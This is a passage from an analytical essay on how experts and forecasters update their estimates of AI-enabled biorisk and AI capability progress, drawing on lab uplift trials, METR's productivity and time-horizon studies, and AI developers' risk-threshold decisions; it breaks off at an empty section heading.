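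A careful conditional forecast would already allow for the more serious version of the argument, which is that a test AI passes five years early was probably easier than it looked. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the test is easy, and gives a model a 60% chance of passing by early 2026 if the test is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. A pass then raises the probability that the test is easy to 75%. If the expert puts the epidemic risk after a pass at 0.3% for an easy test and 5.1% for a hard one, the weighted average is 1.5%. An expert who reached 1.5% in this way can't later cite the test being easy as a reason to stay at 0.3%.

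Few people work through a survey question like that. The experts more likely imagined a model passing a test that was still fully informative. If so, their 1.5% estimate was too high from the start, and staying near 0.3% might have been closer to the right response than moving to 1.5% as they had said they would.

Surveying the first panel again would settle much of this, because researchers could compare each expert's new estimate with their earlier conditional forecast. Researchers would need to ask the experts whether they accept that o3 met the condition, and what they would estimate if no new safeguards existed. If the second answer were near 1.5%, the experts had updated as they had forecast. If it were near 0.3%, they had either underreacted to the result or overstated its importance beforehand, and researchers would have to ask for their reasons to tell which.

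TIME reported in July 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute planned such a survey, but the institute does not appear to have published one. Its 2026 survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a different panel about different outcomes, but it collected conditional forecasts that someone could use later. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, about 13 times as high.

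### What forecasters expected from the trial

The second panel's main task was to predict the results of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups for eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their safety filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial and counts participants as successful if they completed all three core tasks.

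Everyone expected AI to help:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, as did four of the 77 with it. The superforecasters came closest to predicting this and the virologists did worst, though the ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating what novices could do without AI. They expected AI to add only ten percentage points, close to the superforecasters' eight.

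METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, published an account of the lessons by one of the trial's designers. The designer reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The designer also recommends registering predictions before such trials, because the registered predictions gave the team a useful point of comparison. Without them, experts could have told themselves afterwards that they had expected no effect.

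### How far the result moved them

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of no outbreak. The 15 who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and fell to 0.10%, a slightly larger ratio of 1.8.

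If the forecasters who changed their minds had been equally likely to raise or lower their forecasts, a split as lopsided as 26 to nine would occur less than once in a hundred times. The split is unlikely to be chance, but the trial may not fully explain it. Participants also saw each other's forecasts, and the range of answers narrowed. Someone at 5% who learns that the typical answer is 0.3% has a reason to lower their forecast regardless of the trial. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Parry and colleagues give the original median of all 77 forecasters as 0.3% in their text but refer to 0.2% in a footnote.

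The panel also considered what it would believe if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models:

| Success with AI in a 2026 repeat | Median outbreak risk | Odds compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 25% | 0.7% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.4 times |

In the middle row, 5% of the group without AI succeeds, so AI multiplies the success rate by five, and the estimated risk a little more than doubles. The estimate in the last row is close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. The two panels therefore seem to have taken practical help to novices about equally seriously. This is evidence that the second panel started at 0.3% because its members doubted that a test score amounted to such help, rather than because they were less worried in general.

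*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a rough check on these numbers, using a simple model of attacks by lone individuals or very small groups. Righetti, who also worked on the trial, estimated that if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%.

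These increases, of six or seven times, are much larger than the panel's. But the panel's outcome also covers accidents and attacks by states or large groups, which AI help for novices would affect much less. If lone attackers account for 0.1 percentage points of the panel's 0.3%, and that part rises to 0.6 points, the total becomes 0.8%. The panel's 0.7% for a successful trial is reasonable by this model, although the model's ranges are wide. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

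The conditional forecasts can also serve as a benchmark for the revision that followed. Before the result, the panel's median forecast for the AI group was 27%. A hypothetical forecaster might have given a one-in-four chance to a result near 5%, one in two to a result near 25% and one in four to a result near 50%. Given the risks in the table, this forecaster should have started with an overall risk of 0.75% and lowered it to 0.3% when the trial result was near 5%, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. The panel's median started at 0.3% and changed by a ratio of 0.67.

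On this comparison, the forecasters' initial estimates were too low given what they expected of the trial, and they then reacted too little to the surprise. But the benchmark is loose, because the questions were about models from 2026, and a failure by those models would be more reassuring about 2028 than a failure by models from mid-2025. The panel also answered questions of this kind in both surveys, and Parry and colleagues report one set of medians in their summary without saying which survey it comes from. If it comes from the second, the forecasters already knew the first trial's result, and the figures aren't an advance benchmark for it.

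### How much a null result should count

The trial's results provide another way to judge the revision. Nine people succeeded, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, the probability that exactly four of the nine successes would fall in that group is about 25%. The panel's median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it imply that AI would multiply the odds of success by 2.7, which would make the probability about 5%. The result therefore favors "no difference" over the panel's forecast by a likelihood ratio of nearly 5. The ratio is only 2.4 when "no difference" is compared with a smaller effect that doubles the odds.

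The trial was less decisive than intended because its designers had expected many more successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". The organization is somewhat confident that AI had no large effect, but much less confident that it had no modest effect.

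The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who concluded from the headline that AI was useless to novices would have overreacted.

To translate this into outbreak risk, suppose a forecaster thought it equally likely that AI made no difference and that it helped as much as the panel expected. If the risk is 0.18% in the first case and 0.42% in the second, the average is 0.3% and the ratio is 2.3, as in the panel's conditional forecasts. The trial cuts the probability of the second case from 50% to about 17%, which lowers the overall risk to 0.22%, compared with the panel's final median of 0.2%.

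The evidence may not have justified even that much movement, because the forecasts were about 2028 and the trial tested models that would be about three years old by then. If help from mid-2025 models would make the 2028 risk only 1.5 times as high, the same calculation gives 0.26%. In a survey where people tend to answer in round numbers, someone who should move from 0.3% to 0.26% will probably not change their answer. The 30 forecasters who kept the same answer weren't necessarily conservative, and those who had expected little effect from AI had even less reason to move.

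So a null result from a small trial of old models is a poor reason to expect the estimated risk to drop much. The trial may also have understated what AI could do at the time. According to the METR account, many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and outsiders can take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

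The same trial was, however, strong evidence about how well novices do without AI. If 30% of unaided novices could succeed under its conditions, as the median virologist had forecast, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about once in two million trials. Virologists who held that view should have revised it drastically. The panel as a whole lowered its estimates of what novices can achieve by considerably more than its estimate of the outbreak risk. It was right to lower the outbreak estimate by less, because that risk also depends on how many people would want to cause an epidemic, whether anyone would stop them, and how often accidents happen.

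The forecasters reacted most strongly when they predicted the next trial. Before seeing the result, they had expected 27% success with mid-2025 models. Afterward, their median forecast for a repeat with 2026 models was 7% success with AI, rising to 11% by 2030. How far they should have lowered their forecast depends on how confident they were in the original 27%. A forecaster who gave it as much weight as ten participants would combine it with the four successes in 77 and arrive at 7.7% for the same mid-2025 models. By that calculation, a 7% forecast for 2026 models allows for no improvement over the year.

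This may be an example of the gap Fan and colleagues found in the laboratory, where people overreacted when forecasting the next outcome but not when inferring what produced the outcomes. Half of the panel's forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, close to the trial's 5.2% and 6.6%. Experts in the first study had just underestimated AI's progress on the virology test by five years, which was a reason to allow for more improvement.

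A later analysis also suggests that 7% was too low. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and concluded that future trials could find more benefit.

The forecasters couldn't have known this when they revised their estimates, but it should affect how they interpret the trial now. Anyone who lowered their estimate because the trial seemed to show that novices can't learn hands-on skills from a chatbot has reason to reverse part of that revision, though those who attributed the result to weak models have less to reverse. If a repeat finds that 25% of novices succeed with AI, the panel's median should rise to 0.7%, according to its own conditional forecast.

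## Forecasters and METR's measurements of AI agents

People who forecast AI progress get new evidence far more often than biosecurity experts do, and much of it comes from METR. In a 2025 METR trial, AI helped programmers far less than almost anyone had predicted. In METR's 2026 tests, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, scored above most forecasts.

### Programmers who felt faster

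*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

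METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They knew the study's design, and METR offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer.

| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
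| Measured result | 19% more |

The trial's confidence interval runs from 2% more time to 39% more. Counting only sampling error, the result is more than eight standard errors from the experts' forecasts, so anyone who trusted the design should have stopped believing that AI was saving these programmers a third of their time. The evidence that AI slowed them down is much weaker, favoring a 19% slowdown over no effect by a likelihood ratio of about 11. Someone who had thought no effect nine times as likely as a 19% slowdown should have ended up thinking the slowdown only slightly more likely than no effect.

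The programmers' own estimate moved four percentage points when the measured effect was 43 points away, but this may not be the extreme conservatism it looks like. They apparently gave the estimate before they knew the result, so they had only their own experience to go on. They did each task only once, with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

One programmer's 15 or so tasks are a sixteenth of the data, so an estimate from them alone would have about four times the trial's margin of error and could easily have fallen anywhere between 36% less time and more than twice as much. If a programmer began 95% sure that AI would save between 5% and 39% of the time, updating by Bayes' rule would lower the estimated saving from 24% to about 20% on average. The programmers' average estimate fell by that amount, so they may have updated correctly on what they could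 see, even though they were wrong about AI.

Once METR published the measured result, the developers in the study had reason to revise their estimates much further. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was believable a few months earlier but much harder to believe with newer models.

### How people read the trial, and METR's revision

Becker and colleagues warned readers against applying the result to other settings. They examined 21 possible explanations for it and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size. A newcomer to a small project might well have worked faster with AI.

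METR's trial was widely summarized as showing that AI makes programmers slower. A blogger at Birchtree, in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, recalled that the study was "all over the place" and had only just discovered METR's February 2026 update. People who generalized from the trial to all programming with AI overreacted, though nobody appears to have measured how many did.

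METR had started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. But the difference between the returning programmers' result and the original 19% slowdown is about 2.3 standard errors if the two trials are treated as independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

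METR did not trust these figures, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. It concluded that AI was likely speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

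Some readers then overreacted to the update, and others underreacted. According to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), some people presented it as proof of an 18% productivity gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the update as leaving the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although the estimate had changed sign. The update justified moving moderately away from the slowdown estimate, with wide uncertainty.

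### A year's forecast, nearly used up in 18 days

METR is better known for its time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. In METR's original results, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and found the same long-run rate, but growth since 2024 had been faster.

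The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from 1.5 hours was almost nine-tenths of the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

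The forecasts closely match the older trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December, compared with 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months. Giving the two trends equal weight would have produced a forecast between four and five hours, so the typical panelist seems to have put little weight on two years of faster growth. We would expect this lag from Massey and Wu's experiments when the underlying process has changed.

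The longer-range forecasts are harder to explain. The median expert gave even odds that AI agents would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Even on the seven-month trend, they would reach it around September 2027, so this expert was predicting a sharp slowdown. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. By April the recent data suggested that progress was speeding up, though there may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power.

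In October, Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts and his own in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most were too low, and superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. Todd explains that his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one because he couldn't tell which would last. He had forecast an 80% horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he judged that forecast to be on track.

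However, scoring forecasts early makes them look too low. If the actual result passes a December forecast in October, the forecast is certainly an underestimate, but nobody can confirm an overestimate until December. This bias doesn't explain the whole pattern, since some of the benchmark scores Todd lists had passed his end-of-2026 forecasts by the end of 2025.

METR updated its measurements on November 20, adding much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would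 rise from the Mythos figure in May to nearly seven hours by the end of December, about twice the median expert's forecast.

### What a longer horizon is evidence of

A January 2026 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to judge a revision to these numbers. Cotra expected the best 50% horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon because the model may fail half the time. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

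The new evidence was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks and Opus 4.6 had solved many of them. But Cotra also considered that the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that other agents had finished well-specified projects that would take people weeks. Doubling every four months from 12 hours would give nearly 70 hours by December.

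METR's November update doesn't settle which forecast was better, because the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, while Cotra's revised forecast was about the kind of task in the old set. She had also warned that METR might be unable to build tasks long enough to measure the true horizon by then. Forecasters who conclude that they underestimated progress should check that their forecast and the result are based on the same measurement.

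News coverage was less careful about uncertainty. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the February results "turned the dial from feverish to panicked". That reaction was to one model's score, which had a more than tenfold range of uncertainty, although the longer trend was much firmer evidence.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, supports that distinction. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the Mythos figure of about three hours could be anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours.

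The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For an AI, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who treated every tenfold gain as equal evidence would have overreacted to the first increase or underreacted to the second.

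It is also unclear how well horizons measure AI's ability to do real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times as long as figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. METR's own November tests included work that needs judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' evaluations useful. So forecasters could be right to raise their predictions of the next horizon a lot but their estimates of AI's usefulness in research by less.

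### Nine months of revisions, and results that would change minds

The same spring survey repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists answered on the writer Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

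Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer. That could be conservatism, since AI had progressed faster than most of their forecasts. But AI's effect on society in 2040 depends on many things besides how soon models pass certain tests, and someone already at level 8 had little room to move up.

The large revisions were surprisingly mixed. About 15% of the panelists (roughly 40 people) raised their answers by more than one point, and 11% (29) lowered theirs by more than one. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time. These panelists had lived through the same nine months of news, so either they interpreted it very differently or many of their answers are very noisy.

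Around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR and the institute had asked a smaller group which results would change their minds. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. They then gave forecasts conditional on several hypothetical results.

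If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median would barely move, to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills, because many already expected this by 2027.

Forecasters are right to update little on a result they already expect. If a forecaster is 95% sure that models will pass a test, their estimate already reflects nearly all of the effect of a pass, and only a failure could change it much. The experts may also have expected success on the month-long projects. If they thought success 90% likely, the martingale property means that their estimate given a failure should be 15.5%, so a failure would have moved them nine times as far as a success. But these figures are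 medians from eight people who sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Forecasters who moved later, then earlier

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Over the rest of 2025, both moved their predicted dates for advanced AI later, as did several other well-known forecasters. In 2026 they moved those dates earlier.

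The delay is compatible with the faster growth of time horizons in 2025, because fast progress can still fall short of expectations. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explained this in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that 50% horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Instead, they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and there had been no very large jump. Anyone who had considered eight hours a serious possibility had to lower the probability they gave it, even though progress was faster than the historical trend.

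Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% as more data arrived.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then gave earlier dates for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both had estimated that horizons doubled every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

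Small changes in the doubling time have large effects on such dates. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and must reach three working years, or about 6,000 hours. That takes 12 doublings, or five and a half years at 5.5 months per doubling and four years at 4 months. Cutting the requirement to one working year brings the date forward by only another six months. The group's model is more complicated, but a modest change in the estimated growth rate can produce a revision of a year and a half.

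Kokotajlo may also have counted some evidence twice. The new estimate of the doubling time already included the horizon measured for Opus 4.6, and he then lowered the requirement because the same model impressed him. The second adjustment is justified only to the extent that he learned something from using the model that the score did not capture.

The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below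 4%.

They were now forecasting a more demanding milestone, the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters in the group now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

A result so unlikely under a model should cause a large revision if it is correct. But METR said it would not be surprised by a true overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who believed the 1.7 speed-up had a 4% probability would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 just to reach even odds.

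There are two reasons not to call this overreaction. First, the forecasters had never fully trusted their model, and a failed prediction is a reason to trust it less. Second, they had a rough substitute for a conditional forecast in the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for the milestone in those runs was February 2027, and adding their estimate of the smaller speed-up in May made it later. Their stated view of "some point in 2027" therefore went no further than the old model implied, although this check takes METR's estimate at face value.

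In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considered the same evidence strong support for the claim that AI would soon automate AI research, because AI was already better at research, and improving faster, than Davidson had thought. Davidson considered it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until superintelligence. A twofold speed-up had ruled out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any acceleration, but such a shortage could still appear later.

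### Testing a record of revisions

A forecaster who moves a predicted date later one year and earlier the next can look erratic. Augenblick and Rabin's test compares movement, the sum of squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, the two should be equal on average.

To see why, let p be today's probability and q the probability after the next piece of evidence. By the martingale property, the average of q is p. The expected squared change, the average of (q − p)², is therefore the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), equals the same quantity because the average of q is p. Adding up the steps gives the same equality for a whole series of revisions.

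Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 20%, then 50%, 30% and 60%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22. On average, uncertainty should fall by as much as the belief moves. Here it rises from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, an increase of 0.08, so the excess movement is 0.22 + 0.08 = 0.30.

A Bayesian could easily produce this series, even though it looks damning. The chance that a Bayesian at 20% ever reaches 50% can be as high as 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. From there, the chance of falling to 30% can be as high as 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%, and the chance of then climbing to 60% can be as high as 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%. The product of these chances is 14%, so up to one in seven forecasters who start at 20% and handle every piece of evidence correctly could make swings this large. A critic who searches a hundred records for an erratic one will probably find one.

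The published record of the AI Futures forecasters is even less suitable for the test. It consists mostly of median dates rather than probabilities of a fixed event, and the milestone changed between April and November. A proper test would need many separate questions, each with every forecaster's successive probabilities that the same milestone will arrive by the same date.

### Alarm that people can see coming

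Carlsmith's essay on predictable updating begins with a pattern he noticed among people who follow AI. When a new model comes out that is better than the last one, people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried. If they had expected the improvement, seeing it should have changed their level of worry only a little. Carlsmith argues that they should work out now how worried they will be when they see much better systems, and be that worried already.

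Carlsmith blames the gap between what people believe on reflection and what feels real to them. In 2023, researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw their paper, he felt more inclined to think he lived in a simulation. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. The paper made an event he already expected more vivid without adding much evidence.

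This differs from the laboratory finding that people overreact to weak signals. Carlsmith's gut reaction was too large for the evidence in the paper, but it could still have brought his feelings closer to what he should have believed all along. In his view, someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake and say 10%, rather than defend the old number for consistency.

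A short reply, *Somewhat against “just update all the way”*, argues that not everyone whose worry rises steadily should jump to the end of the trend. Suppose someone thinks AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe. They give a solution an 8% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, which leaves a 20% chance that none arrives. After one year without a solution, the probability of catastrophe is 20 / 92, or about 22%. After five years it is 20 / 60, or about 33%. Their worry rises with each year that passes without a solution, but they have made no mistake, because each year there was also a chance that a solution would reduce it to zero.

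Carlsmith accepts cases like this, so the disagreement is mostly about how common they are. Forecasters who defend a steady drift in their estimates should be able to name the event that would have sharply lowered them, and say how likely they thought it was. For time horizons, that event might be a plateau, and someone who gave it a 30% chance could reasonably raise their forecasts a little with each new model that continued the trend. But that reasoning cannot justify forecasts that repeatedly fall far below the results.

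A commenter on the reply pointed out that a steady trend can also come from counting the same evidence repeatedly. Someone may raise their estimate each time another person announces a change of mind, even though all of those people are reacting to one discovery. The right correction is then to move the estimate partway back, because jumping to the end of the trend would make the error worse.

METR's November report created a risk of counting the same evidence more than once, because Lifland's group, Davidson and others wrote about it within a week. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, was among those who found it alarming, though she had not seen the unredacted version. A reader who has already updated on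 the report should update again only on what each post adds, such as Davidson's argument about computing power.

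## AI developers deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

A developer about to release a model has to turn its risk estimate into a decision, whereas forecasters can stop at a probability. Anthropic's decisions are the easiest to follow. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compared how eight developers test for biological danger and found that Anthropic had published the most detail.

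### How doubt becomes a decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets risk thresholds, levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025 the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody can test that directly, so staff use substitutes such as virology quizzes, trials in which people plan how to acquire a weapon, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

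According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company must add the stronger protections if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Unclear results therefore also require the stronger protections.

Suppose staff must add safeguards unless the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is under 5%, and they start at 20%. They run the test from the first worked example, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. It does not flag the model, so the probability falls to 5.9%. The evidence was reassuring and the staff updated correctly, but they still have to add the safeguards. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger may therefore be less worried than it was before the test.

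### Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3

The evidence on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 came mostly from comparing it with older models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests, and some of the outside red-teamers found it different in kind from anything they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for stronger protections, though it had not established that they were necessary. It released the model with tighter security against theft and with classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with biological weapons. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model fell short of the threshold.

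An observer can learn little from this launch about how far Anthropic's belief moved, because the company had chosen the safeguards in advance. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, partly so that it could start improving them early. It would probably have launched the model with the same safeguards if the test results had been mildly reassuring.

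Applying safeguards to Opus 4 was not necessarily an overreaction, even though Anthropic accepted costs and false alarms without showing that the model was dangerous. Suppose staff thought there was a 4% chance that the model had crossed the threshold before the tests and an 8% chance afterwards, an update that requires a likelihood ratio of only about 2. With the costs in the first section's example, the break-even probability for a fully effective safeguard is 5%, so acting at 8% is correct. A critic would have a stronger case questioning the costs or how well the safeguards work.

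Ho and Berg thought the precaution was largely justified, although they considered the evidence weak. Most of the tests they reviewed left out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, so good scores did not show that an amateur could make a weapon. They also couldn't interpret some of the results. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic defined the danger level as a multiple of that score. Ho and Berg pointed out that a multiple of five would require a score of 125%. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%, so outsiders could not calculate a likelihood ratio from the result.

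OpenAI had reached the opposite decision a month earlier, judging that its o3 model was still below the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and releasing it. On OpenAI's version of the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, noticed that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, while SecureBio's recommended format asks for all the correct answers and is much harder. When SecureBio tested the models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

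Scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling. If so, o3 would have tied with o1 whether or not it was better, so the tie had a likelihood ratio near 1 and should not have changed anyone's view. A critic could accuse OpenAI of conservatism if it took the tie as a sign that the danger had not grown. In OpenAI's defense, SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

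Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same spring, compared the model's scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report would have seen that the model had improved somewhat, but not that it was at or above expert level.

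### The higher threshold in 2026

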